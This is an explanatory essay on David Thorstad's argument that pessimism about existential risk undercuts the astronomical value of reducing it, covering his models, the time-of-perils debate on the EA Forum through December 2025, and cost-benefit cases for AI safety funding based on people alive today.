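# Do David Thorstad's arguments undercut near-term AI risk work, or only longtermism based on astronomical stakes?

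## Thorstad's 2022 argument that high risk lowers the value of preventing extinction

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently and drastically loses its prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) outside human control. Such events could kill billions of people, which is reason enough to prevent them. Many philosophers see a further reason, which goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

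That thought is one of the main supports of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form of it, which holds that the best options in today's most important decisions are also near-best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future. Reducing existential risk is the standard example of such an option. Much of the work on existential risk now concerns AI, and some defenders of AI risk work say it would be worth the money even if only people alive today counted. An argument against longtermism might not affect that case.

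The philosopher David Thorstad began the exchange as a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had published Greaves and MacAskill's paper. (Vanderbilt University's profile, *David Thorstad*, now lists him as an assistant professor there.) In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that two popular claims are in tension. The astronomical value thesis holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomically high expected value, meaning value weighted by its probability. Existential risk pessimism holds that existential risk this century is very high. Thorstad uses a working figure of 20%, which is close to published estimates. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for extinction alone.

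Thorstad posted a shorter version on the EA Forum on 12 August 2022, according to the forum's *Time of perils* page. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Thorstad then revised the argument and added further models in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

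Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk counts against the astronomical value thesis. Most people would expect it to support the thesis, since large risks usually deserve more attention than small ones. He grants longtermists their ethics, including the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. His objection is based entirely on arithmetic about how long humanity can expect to last.

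### The Simple Model

The starting point is a model that comes from Ord. Write v for the value of one century of human life and r for the risk of extinction in each century. The model holds both constant, and it treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so that nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the world is

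v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the entire future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f of itself, without changing the risk in later centuries. With f at 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by fr, here two percentage points. Getting through secures this century and opens up the expected future beyond it, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The value of the action is therefore

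fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out. At 20% risk, cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth 0.1v. At 2% risk, the same relative cut adds only a fifth of a percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. A pessimist and an optimist should therefore value the same relative cut equally, and at no more than v, the value of eliminating this century's risk. In a blog post also called *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad describes that ceiling as "nothing to sneeze at, but hardly astronomical". An action that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

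The total fv has two parts. The chance of saving the present century is worth frv, and the later centuries contribute f(1 − r)v. For a 10% cut, these are 0.02v and 0.08v when the risk is 20%, and 0.002v and 0.098v when it is 2%. As the risk rises, the benefit within this century grows in proportion, and only the benefit from later centuries shrinks. Thorstad does not need to separate the two because the astronomical value thesis concerns their sum.

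Relative cuts may be the wrong thing to compare, since bringing a risk from 20% down to 10% could be much harder than bringing it from 2% to 1%. But if we compare equal absolute cuts, the action is worth less when the risk is higher. Let f now stand for the percentage points taken off the risk. The chance of survival rises by f and survival is still worth v/r, so the action is worth fv/r. Taking a tenth of a point off a risk of 20% is worth 0.005v, while taking the same amount off a risk of 0.2% is worth 0.5v, a hundred times as much. Both cuts add the same chance of reaching the future, but that future is expected to be much shorter when the risk is 20%.

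### When later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may hold more people, with longer and better lives, so constant value is a pessimistic assumption. Thorstad relaxes it in steps. If the Nth century from now is worth N times the present one, a relative cut of f in this century's risk is worth fv/r. If it is worth N² times as much, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². The appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth, which would fit a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. The cut is then worth fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³. For a 10% relative cut, the results are as follows.

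| Value of the Nth century | Worth of the cut at r = 20% | Worth of the cut at r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| v (constant) | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Nv (linear) | 0.5v | 50v |
| N²v (quadratic) | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| N³v (cubic) | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

Growth raises the figures in both columns, but the optimist's far more. The optimist's figure is 100 times the pessimist's with linear growth, about 11,000 times with quadratic growth and more than a million times with cubic growth. This is because the most valuable centuries come late, and at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. For the same reason, a delay before cubic growth begins would sharply reduce the pessimist's 60.5v.

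Exponential growth is an exception to the pattern. At a risk of 20% per century, if the value of a century rises by 25% or more each century forever, the future is infinitely valuable. Thorstad calls endless exponential growth implausible, and points out that income per person, growing at 2.1% a year, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. This rules out endless growth, but it is a weaker reply to growth that is fast for a few centuries and then stops at a very high level. A commenter on the forum post raised this case, and suggested that the present century may be worth less than a billionth of what a century could be worth in the long run. If value reached that plateau next century, a 10% cut in risk would be worth about 80 million v, even at a constant risk of 20%. Thorstad replied that he had not explicitly considered such a curve. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk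 Mitigation* later extended the model to other patterns of risk and growth. The plateau is a real gap in the 2022 argument, though it requires value to rise enormously and soon.

Thorstad also drops the assumption that people today can affect only this century's risk. If each century has the same value v, cutting the risk r by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. With a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of the value of one century, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries.

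### The time of perils

Thorstad concludes that the pessimist needs the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that technological civilisations either learn to limit their own powers or destroy themselves.

Let N be the length of the perilous period in centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let V_SAFE be the value of the future once the risk has fallen. If the later risk is s per century, V_SAFE is v(1 − s)/s, by the same sum as before. A relative cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

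fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE.

The first term covers the perilous centuries and cannot exceed v. The second, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor", is the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the remaining N − 1 perilous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

Suppose the present risk is 20%, the cut is 10%, the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%. V_SAFE is then 999v. The first term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.036v and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 999 = 15.98v, so the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160, but its table gives 16; 160 is the figure for a later risk of 0.01%.) If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the chance of surviving the other 49 is about 1 in 56,000, so the second term nearly vanishes and the cut is worth 0.1v again.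 The table gives more cases with the same present risk and cut.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Large values appear only towards the bottom left, where the period of danger is short and very little risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life probably follows. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make the remaining days good.

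In the forum version Thorstad drew a general rule from the models: within reason, the lower people think existential risk is, the keener they should be to reduce it. A commenter objected that the rule fails in the time of perils model whenever N is smaller than 1/r. Differentiation bears this out. The present risk enters the crucial factor only through r(1 − r)^(N−1), and the derivative of that expression is

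(1 − r)^(N−1) − (N − 1)r(1 − r)^(N−2) = (1 − r)^(N−2) × (1 − Nr),

which is positive as long as Nr is less than 1. The first term of the formula rises with r as well. At Ord's one in six, then, higher risk makes a relative cut more valuable if the danger will last less than 600 years. The effect can be large. With N = 2 and a later risk of 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth about 2v if the present risk is 2%, and 16v if it is 20%.

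The correction applies only to relative reductions in risk. In the same setting, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 9.8v if the present risk is 2% and 8v if it is 20%, so pessimism still lowers the value, though not by much. Either way, the clash between the two theses is not much of a problem for someone who expects a short time of perils. Ord expects one, since *The Precipice* gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which would be impossible if the risk stayed near one in six. Thorstad's argument against such a pessimist therefore depends on whether the time of perils hypothesis is believable.

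### Wisdom, growth and space

Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given people new means of destruction. Future technology will be even more powerful, so their reasoning seems to imply that the risk will grow. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall instead, and finds each too weak to support the drop that the model requires.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should rise so fast, or how it would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Greater unity among nations, for example, would make governments take foreigners' deaths into account. But the largest states already contain at least a twentieth of humanity, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason to protect its people. Political reforms can make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject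 a government much more patient than they are.

The economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, and in 2022 Thorstad thought it was probably the best of the three. In Aschenbrenner's model, an economy divides its workers between producing consumer goods, which raises existential risk, and safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. A society that allocates its labour optimally will therefore shift workers into safety, and the risk will rise for a time and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, whose dangers grow with technology rather than consumption, and that the model's result need not hold when technology drives the risk. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that turns asteroids away from Earth could also turn them towards it. Real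 governments also don't allocate labour optimally, because each would rather leave global safety to the others.

Settlements on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars. The distances between stars might give real protection, but only after many millennia, and the perilous period in the model can last only a few centuries.

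These objections show that the hypothesis lacks good support, but they don't show that it is false. Thorstad called it "probably false" in the abstract of the 2022 paper and "questionable" in the journal version. The difference matters because even a small chance of lasting safety can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the best case in the table, where the 10% cut is worth 160v, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%. The cut is then worth about 1.7v, 17 times its value without that chance. Thorstad accepted the point when forum readers raised it, and agreed that odds of one in a million could be enough on some assumptions about growth. He replied that a sharp fall in risk followed by permanent safety is a very specific prediction, which deserves a low probability until someone gives a positive argument for it. Versions in which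 risk falls and then rises again are easier to believe, and they are worth much less. He also saw the result as one of several reasons to lower the longtermist's total, so it need not defeat longtermism by itself.

On the forum, Thorstad recommended becoming "slightly" less confident in the astronomical value thesis, which might still be true but was no longer obvious, and slightly more favorable to short-term causes such as global health and poverty. *High risk, low reward* adds that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable, and that the benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify the cost of some of the work. All three versions set aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the time of perils. Thorstad thought this question was too large for the paper, and even more important to get right if the other arguments fail.

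## The dispute over whether AI could end the dangerous period, 2022 to 2026

Readers of the 2022 forum post soon raised the possibility that advanced AI would itself make humanity safe, which Thorstad had set aside. One pasted in a comment that the researcher Carl Shulman had written on 2 September 2022 under another post, *The discount rate is not zero* (2022). That post argues that new dangers will keep appearing, and puts humanity's expected future at about 8,200 years. Shulman thought it quite likely that existential risk would approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The EA Forum now reproduces his reasons on its page about the time of perils.

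Most of them concern technology in general. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop engineered pathogens, local production would let industry regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. AI has two roles. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, would block attacks by AI that doesn't, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

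Shulman gave humanity a better than 50% chance of reaching such a state, and argued that 50% is nearly as good as certainty. When a reader suggested that rogue AI might still pose a risk of 1% to 5% per century, Shulman put it closer to one in a million. In Thorstad's model, if a risk of 20% lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16,000v. If the chance of reaching safety is only 50%, the cut is worth 8,000v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20% forever.

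The one-in-a-million figure assumes that aligned AI has already improved itself very quickly and multiplied. There could then be trillions of aligned systems for every human, and a rogue system would be hopelessly outnumbered. When a commenter raised the AI version of the argument, Thorstad deferred it, replying that his post concerned the other versions. He said he was working on a paper about the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human intelligence.

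Another commenter objected to the assumption of constant risk on statistical grounds. Humanity can face the dangers of the 80th century only if it has survived the previous 79, and it is more likely to have survived them if the risk was low all along. Someone who gives even odds to a permanent risk of 20% per century and a permanent risk of 0.1% should put the risk this century at about 10%. If humanity lasted ten centuries, the 20% figure would become much less likely, and the same person should put the risk in the next century at about 2%.

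This lengthens humanity's expected future but raises the value of reducing risk much less. Cutting risk by a fraction f is worth fv at any constant level of risk, so it is also worth fv to someone who doesn't know the level. The long futures occur in worlds that had little risk to remove. Another participant in the thread warned against double counting by taking the danger from one set of possible worlds and the long future from another. For reducing risk to have a large value, there must be possible worlds where risk is high now and low later, as in the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad has made a related reply to models in which risk steadily declines, arguing that their defenders have to justify the decline.

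### Small credences

Thorstad accepted that a small credence in the time of perils could be enough. He also told a third commenter that critics could remove the longtermist's "zeroes" one consideration at a time. If the best longtermist project looks 10^15 times as good as the best short-term one, a credence of 10^-5 in the time of perils cuts that advantage to 10^10. Doubts about the moral theory might remove another zero, and the chance that the future will be bad might remove one more.

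In this example the longtermist project is still 10^8 times better, so the case for longtermism easily holds. Thorstad suggested that uncertainty about the time of perils might remove between three and ten zeroes, and even removing ten would leave the project 100,000 times better. The method can defeat longtermism only if there are many more doubts of this size, or if the initial advantage was much smaller than 10^15. The doubts also have to be separate, so if an estimate of future population already allows for early extinction, critics can't subtract zeroes for that risk again.

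Thorstad found it more plausible that risk would fall but sometimes rise again than that it would stay low, because people will probably invent more dangerous technologies after today's. In his model, these relapses greatly reduce the value of cutting risk. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, a 10% cut is worth 160v, but only about 0.8v if the risk returns to 20% in one century out of every ten.

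Thorstad also held that even a small credence in the hypothesis needs a positive argument, because its starting probability should be very low. Few quantities in nature rise, drop almost to nothing and then stay there forever. Without a specific reason to expect this pattern, he suggested, one might give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion.

One commenter thought that even 10^-5 was badly miscalibrated, and offered to bet at 2,000 to 1 that within ten years Thorstad would consider the hypothesis more likely than not. The commenter argued that the most surprising part of a time of perils is that risk is high now, which pessimists already accept, and that risk staying high forever is then hardly more natural than risk falling again. Someone replied that sudden shifts, random drift and steady trends all tend to favor continued high risk, and that a short danger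 followed by very low risk is only one way risk could fall. The commenter then conceded that such considerations might lower the probability to between 10% and 0.1%. That range is more reasonable than one in a billion, because Thorstad's argument is addressed to people who already believe present risk is high.

### Aligned AI as the way out

Thorstad had asked for a positive argument, and David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to set out what one would need. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) divides the AI version of the argument into 18 premises, including that misaligned AI is a serious danger now, that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks and keep them solved, and that the resulting future would be long and good. Bernard assigned no probabilities to the premises, but he thought a low credence in the whole argument was reasonable and warned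 that anyone relying on it alone might be acting on a chance of less than 1%.

The number of premises explains some of this. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be about 2%. But some may be unnecessary, as Bernard acknowledged, and many would tend to be true together. For example, an AI that could prevent engineered pandemics could probably help to prevent nuclear war too. Bernard also described futures in which AI makes people richer without making them safer, or speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies.

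Thorstad claims that settling space is unlikely to lower the risk of extinction far enough. In 2022 a commenter suggested that every settlement might found another each century, which would produce over a million in 2,000 years. Thorstad replied that this might be a bit fast, since the nearest star is more than four light years away. Matthew Rendall disputed Thorstad's claim on the EA Forum on 14 April 2024, and a week later he criticized Thorstad's wider argument in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024).

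Rendall began with the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Rendall found the long-run figure much too low, partly because Stern's rate may be wrong. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it is at least ten times too high. If Stern's rate and one a tenth as high are equally credible, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%.

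Rendall's other main reason was that AI may be a different type of risk from nuclear war. The danger from nuclear weapons recurs for as long as they exist, whereas the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a single transition that humanity either survives or doesn't. Such AI may also turn out to be impossible. In either case, a model that repeats the same AI risk every century would exaggerate the danger.

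Surviving that transition would not be enough by itself. Ord estimates the risk over the next century at about 10% from AI, and about 3% each from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity. If the AI risk disappeared but the other 6% continued in every later century, the future would be worth only about 16v. Rendall recognised this, and suggested that a benign AI with a permanent advantage over all rivals might neutralise the other risks too. He put the chance that this or something else would secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why the figure shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that it was a subjective judgement, though he was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. A 5% chance of the future worth 160v is still worth 8v, so Rendall's conclusion follows if one accepts his judgement, but he gave sceptics little reason to accept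 it.

Forum users had still not settled the matter in May 2025, when Mathers (2025) posted *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. In an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, recorded on 11 October 2025, Thorstad said that people tell him they don't need the singularity hypothesis to worry about existential risk, but then appeal to an AI so capable that it removes every other risk. He said that anyone who attributes such powers to AI has to explain where they come from, and in his view "they're coming from a singularity story".

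This is true of Shulman's reply about trillions of aligned systems, but less clearly true of the argument in general. In Thorstad's model, a 10% cut in risk is still worth 82v when the time of perils lasts five centuries, if the later risk is 0.01%. AI could become extremely capable over several centuries without accelerating the whole way, and several of Shulman's other safeguards, such as cheap detection of pathogens, don't need superintelligence. An argument against the singularity hypothesis therefore weakens the case for the quickest route to safety but does not rule out slower ones.

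### The exchange of December 2025

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, responds to a later Thorstad paper, "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk". It concedes a good deal to Thorstad by supposing that there is only a 10% chance that a state of nearly zero risk is possible, and only a 10% chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, would reach that state before another destroyed it. Reducing risk is then worth a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10^48, and lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 adds 10^28 expected lives, or 10^26 after dividing by 100.

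Bentham's Bulldog argues more generally that large numbers of future people leave the short-term case intact only if the probability of each future falls as fast as its size grows, and that any doubt about that rule makes the large numbers matter again. The article adds that a civilisation doomed to end within 10,000 years could still create enormous value if it learned to make vast numbers of happy digital minds. A commenter replied that the case now needed more assumptions than the familiar one, because dangerous technology had to be capable of eliminating all other risks, and that this would put off anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligence.

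Thorstad responded on 26 December 2025 in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on his blog Reflective Altruism. He was also answering the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who had argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad called this the "nontrivial probability gambit", because it assigns a meaningful probability to a claim without offering much new evidence for it. Anyone can name hypotheses with huge stakes. Thorstad's example was a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and he would readily put its probability below 10^-100. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims, including that risk will drop by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a billion years. He didn't think it was obvious that this combination deserved a probability of 1%,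 or even 10^-15.

Thorstad can't win the argument on expected value alone by raising ordinary doubts about whether AI could end the dangerous period. In a passage he quotes, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-directed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At $5,000 per life, the price Thorstad mentioned in the interview, the same money would save 200,000 people now. The AI spending does better if averting the catastrophe adds more than 20 billion future lives in expectation. If a safe future would hold 10^30 people, any credence in that future above 2 × 10^-20 is enough.

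Thorstad has a better reply for people who ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton would disregard any probability below 5 × 10^-16. A 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe falls below that threshold when multiplied by a credence in a safe future of less than 5 × 10^-11. Thorstad adds that longtermists use the gambit for population size, decision theory and moral theory as well as for the time of perils, and that each use lowers the expected value of their work by further orders of magnitude.

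In the forum comments, Mathers argued that the carols were a poor comparison. Many paths could lead to low risk, and people generally want to survive and will work towards it, but they have no comparable motive for endless carols. This is a good reason to reject a probability like 10^-100 for the time of perils, though it doesn't establish one near 1%. Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. Chappell's essay explained why a hypothesis can matter without being probable, and he thought Thorstad's 2022 paper had overlooked this by moving from "probably false" to a conclusion about the value of reducing risk.

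Thorstad replied in the same thread on 29 December 2025. He wrote that he states no probabilities in his papers because he doesn't think their arguments give adequate grounds for any. He added that referees would make him remove such numbers and that academic readers dislike being told what to think. He calls the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive so that readers can judge for themselves how badly the arguments fail. In his experience, most of those readers are more sceptical of longtermism than he is. Mathers answered that an author can keep a personal estimate private and still make clear that the hypothesis must be extremely improbable, since mere improbability isn't enough. Mathers was right about this, because without such a claim the papers show that the astronomical value thesis depends on the time of perils hypothesis but leave open whether the thesis is false.

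The disagreement is about what happens after the present century. The answer can determine whether cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth 16v or 0.1v, but 0.02v comes from saving the present century in both cases. For the roughly 8 billion people alive today, raising the chance of survival by two percentage points would save up to 160 million lives in expectation, depending on how soon the catastrophe would have come. That number is the same whether aligned AI goes on to protect humanity for a billion years or some other disaster follows in the next century. It does depend on today's risk, which Thorstad told Into AI Safety is "a lot lower than people think it is". If the risk is 2%, the same relative cut would save at most 16 million lives in expectation.

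## The reply that AI risk work is justified by the lives of people alive today

Some people working on AI safety were already justifying it by the lives of people alive today before Thorstad posted his argument on the EA Forum. On 4 July 2022, a writer called AISafetyIsNotLongtermist published *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk. The writer disliked calling AI safety a longtermist cause because newcomers got caught up in arguments about whether future people matter. Even those who became convinced that future people do matter still had to be persuaded that AI was dangerous.

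The post estimated the chance that its author, a 23-year-old man in the UK, would die because of AI. It took the likely arrival dates of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It took the chance that AGI would then cause an existential catastrophe, 7.9%, from a report by Joseph Carlsmith. These figures gave him a 3.7% chance of dying from AI over the next 30 years, compared with 5.3% from natural causes in British mortality tables. AI therefore made up 41% of the total. No other single cause makes up more than a quarter of ordinary deaths, so AI came out as the most likely reason for him to die young.

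A commenter, nostalgebraist, found a small error in the calculation and thought the 41% figure shouldn't motivate anyone, because people who die young usually die of different things from people who die old. The same method would make buses look more important than Alzheimer's disease. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist largely agreed, and accepted that working on AI safety makes little sense as a way to save one's own life, because one person can barely change the risk. The calculation was meant to show that the problem matters to people alive today, and the 3.7% figure is more useful for that than the 41%. If everyone alive faced a 3.7% risk, the expected number of deaths would be about 300 million.

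The result depends heavily on the forecasts. Another pseudonymous post, alternatively titled *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, estimated that its author had a 35% chance of dying from AGI and a 43% chance of surviving to see ageing cured. Neither post estimated how much anyone could reduce the risk, or at what cost.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

Carl Shulman, the researcher who defended the time of perils on the EA Forum, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley do attempt such an estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. In this chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that Thorstad co-edited, they argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all.

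Shulman and Thornley consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next 100 years, they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. With a world population under 9 billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

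The proposed programme includes vaccine research, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Its listed costs over ten years come to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing one.

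They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life, which US agencies derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. For example, if people would pay $700 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021 and $7 million as its lowest. The calculation is as follows.

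- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
- About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

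These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. These benefits don't include lives saved abroad or smaller disasters prevented.

The weak point is the assumed cut in risk, which the chapter illustrates but doesn't defend in detail. On the cautious figures, the programme must cut risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even for Americans alive today, so the assumed cut of 0.1 points leaves little margin. The chapter also gives no separate result for AI. AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk but at most $10 billion of the costs, so most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. By the same method, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points.

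Shulman and Thornley limit their conclusion to what governments should fund. They argue that voters would reject a government that imposed heavy costs on them for tiny reductions in existential risk, whereas cost-benefit analysis is already standard in US regulation. Some projects would fail a cost-benefit test because they do little for people alive today, mainly refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Governments could still pay for these if citizens wanted them, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue that such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best projects pass the test anyway and further spending has diminishing returns.

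### The present century in Thorstad's model

A government programme that saves lives at $2 million each passes this test easily. The cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $2.2 million per American life. A donor who can save a life abroad for $5,000 needs a much better return. The calculations below use Thorstad's Simple Model to show what that would take, but they are not his.

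In that model, saving the present century accounts for a share r of an action's total value fv, where r is this century's risk. If the risk is 20% in every century, someone who cares only about the present century still counts a fifth of the total value, compared with one part in 500 if the risk is 0.2%. High constant risk therefore greatly weakens the astronomical value thesis, but it also brings the longtermist's valuation close to that of someone who cares only about the present.

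Cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points does the same good this century whatever the starting risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001v whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. Cutting the risk by a given proportion does more good when the risk is higher, so pessimism doesn't weaken the argument from present lives in either case. A pessimist might still expect each dollar to achieve less, for instance if the risk is high because AI is so hard to control. But that is a reason to expect a smaller cut, and it has nothing to do with how long humanity will last.

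Suppose a donor has $1 billion, which would save 200,000 lives at $5,000 each. To save the same number of lives in expectation among the 8 billion people alive today, AI work funded with that money must lower the chance of extinction by 200,000 ÷ 8 billion, which is 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. That is a relative reduction of 0.0125% if the risk is 20%, 0.125% if it is 2%, and 2.5% if it is 0.1%.

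The reply also depends on the catastrophe coming while today's people are alive. The model's v includes everyone who lives during the century, many of whom have not been born yet. A commenter on the EA Forum observed that people alive now will be a shrinking and ageing share of the population as the century goes on, so preventing a late catastrophe does much less for them.

The difference is clearer in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, while health charities often save young children, who might gain 60. At 60 years each, the 200,000 lives come to 12 million years. If the AI catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately, the $1 billion must cut the risk by 0.00375 percentage points to save as many years. If it would happen in 20 years, when people alive today will have lived almost half of their remaining years, the required cut is about 0.007 percentage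 points. Work that only postpones a catastrophe is worth even less, because a one-year delay gives each survivor one more year, while prevention would give 20 or 40.

This argument barely appeared in the May 2025 forum thread that asked for a convincing response to Thorstad. Mathers mentioned briefly in the question that AI safety might be good value just for saving current lives, but nobody developed the idea. Most replies defended longtermism, for example by arguing that money for asteroid monitoring does more good in the long run than the best health charity does in the short run. JoshYou came closer, noting that Thorstad's arguments count mainly against the claim that future generations are overwhelmingly more important than present ones. JWS asked why longtermists who are pessimistic about AI don't leave technical safety work and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. One possible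 answer is that, at a pessimist's estimate of 20% risk, safety work would save as many people as the malaria charity if each $1 billion removed only 1/8,000 of that risk.

### Whether AI risk would still come first

Opinions differ on whether AI work meets that standard. In his reply to Scott Alexander's *Long-termism vs existential risk* (2022), William MacAskill doubted that people who care mainly about the near term and people who care about the far future would agree on what to do. He also thought any agreement could easily break down as more money went into the field. But he held that catastrophic risk is enormously important in the near term, and that a sane world would do far more about it even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

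Alexander had worked through a smaller version of the donor's problem. A 1 in a million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 lives, which a good health charity could save for about $30 million. Alexander thought that spending $30 million on existential risk would probably reduce the risk by much more than 1 in a million. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, posted on the EA Forum on 14 August 2022, two days after Thorstad's post, Lifland replied that this wasn't obvious. Lifland also objected to arguments like Shulman's, saying that donors should compare a project with the best alternatives anywhere in the world, not with what the US government will pay to save an American.

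Lifland then made rough cost estimates that counted only people alive today. AI work came out at $375 per life saved, global health at $4,500, and animal welfare at $450 for the equivalent of one human life. The AI figure assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of a 10% risk. Lifland regarded these estimates as uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, and so concluded that people who don't care about future generations have no clear reason to put AI first.

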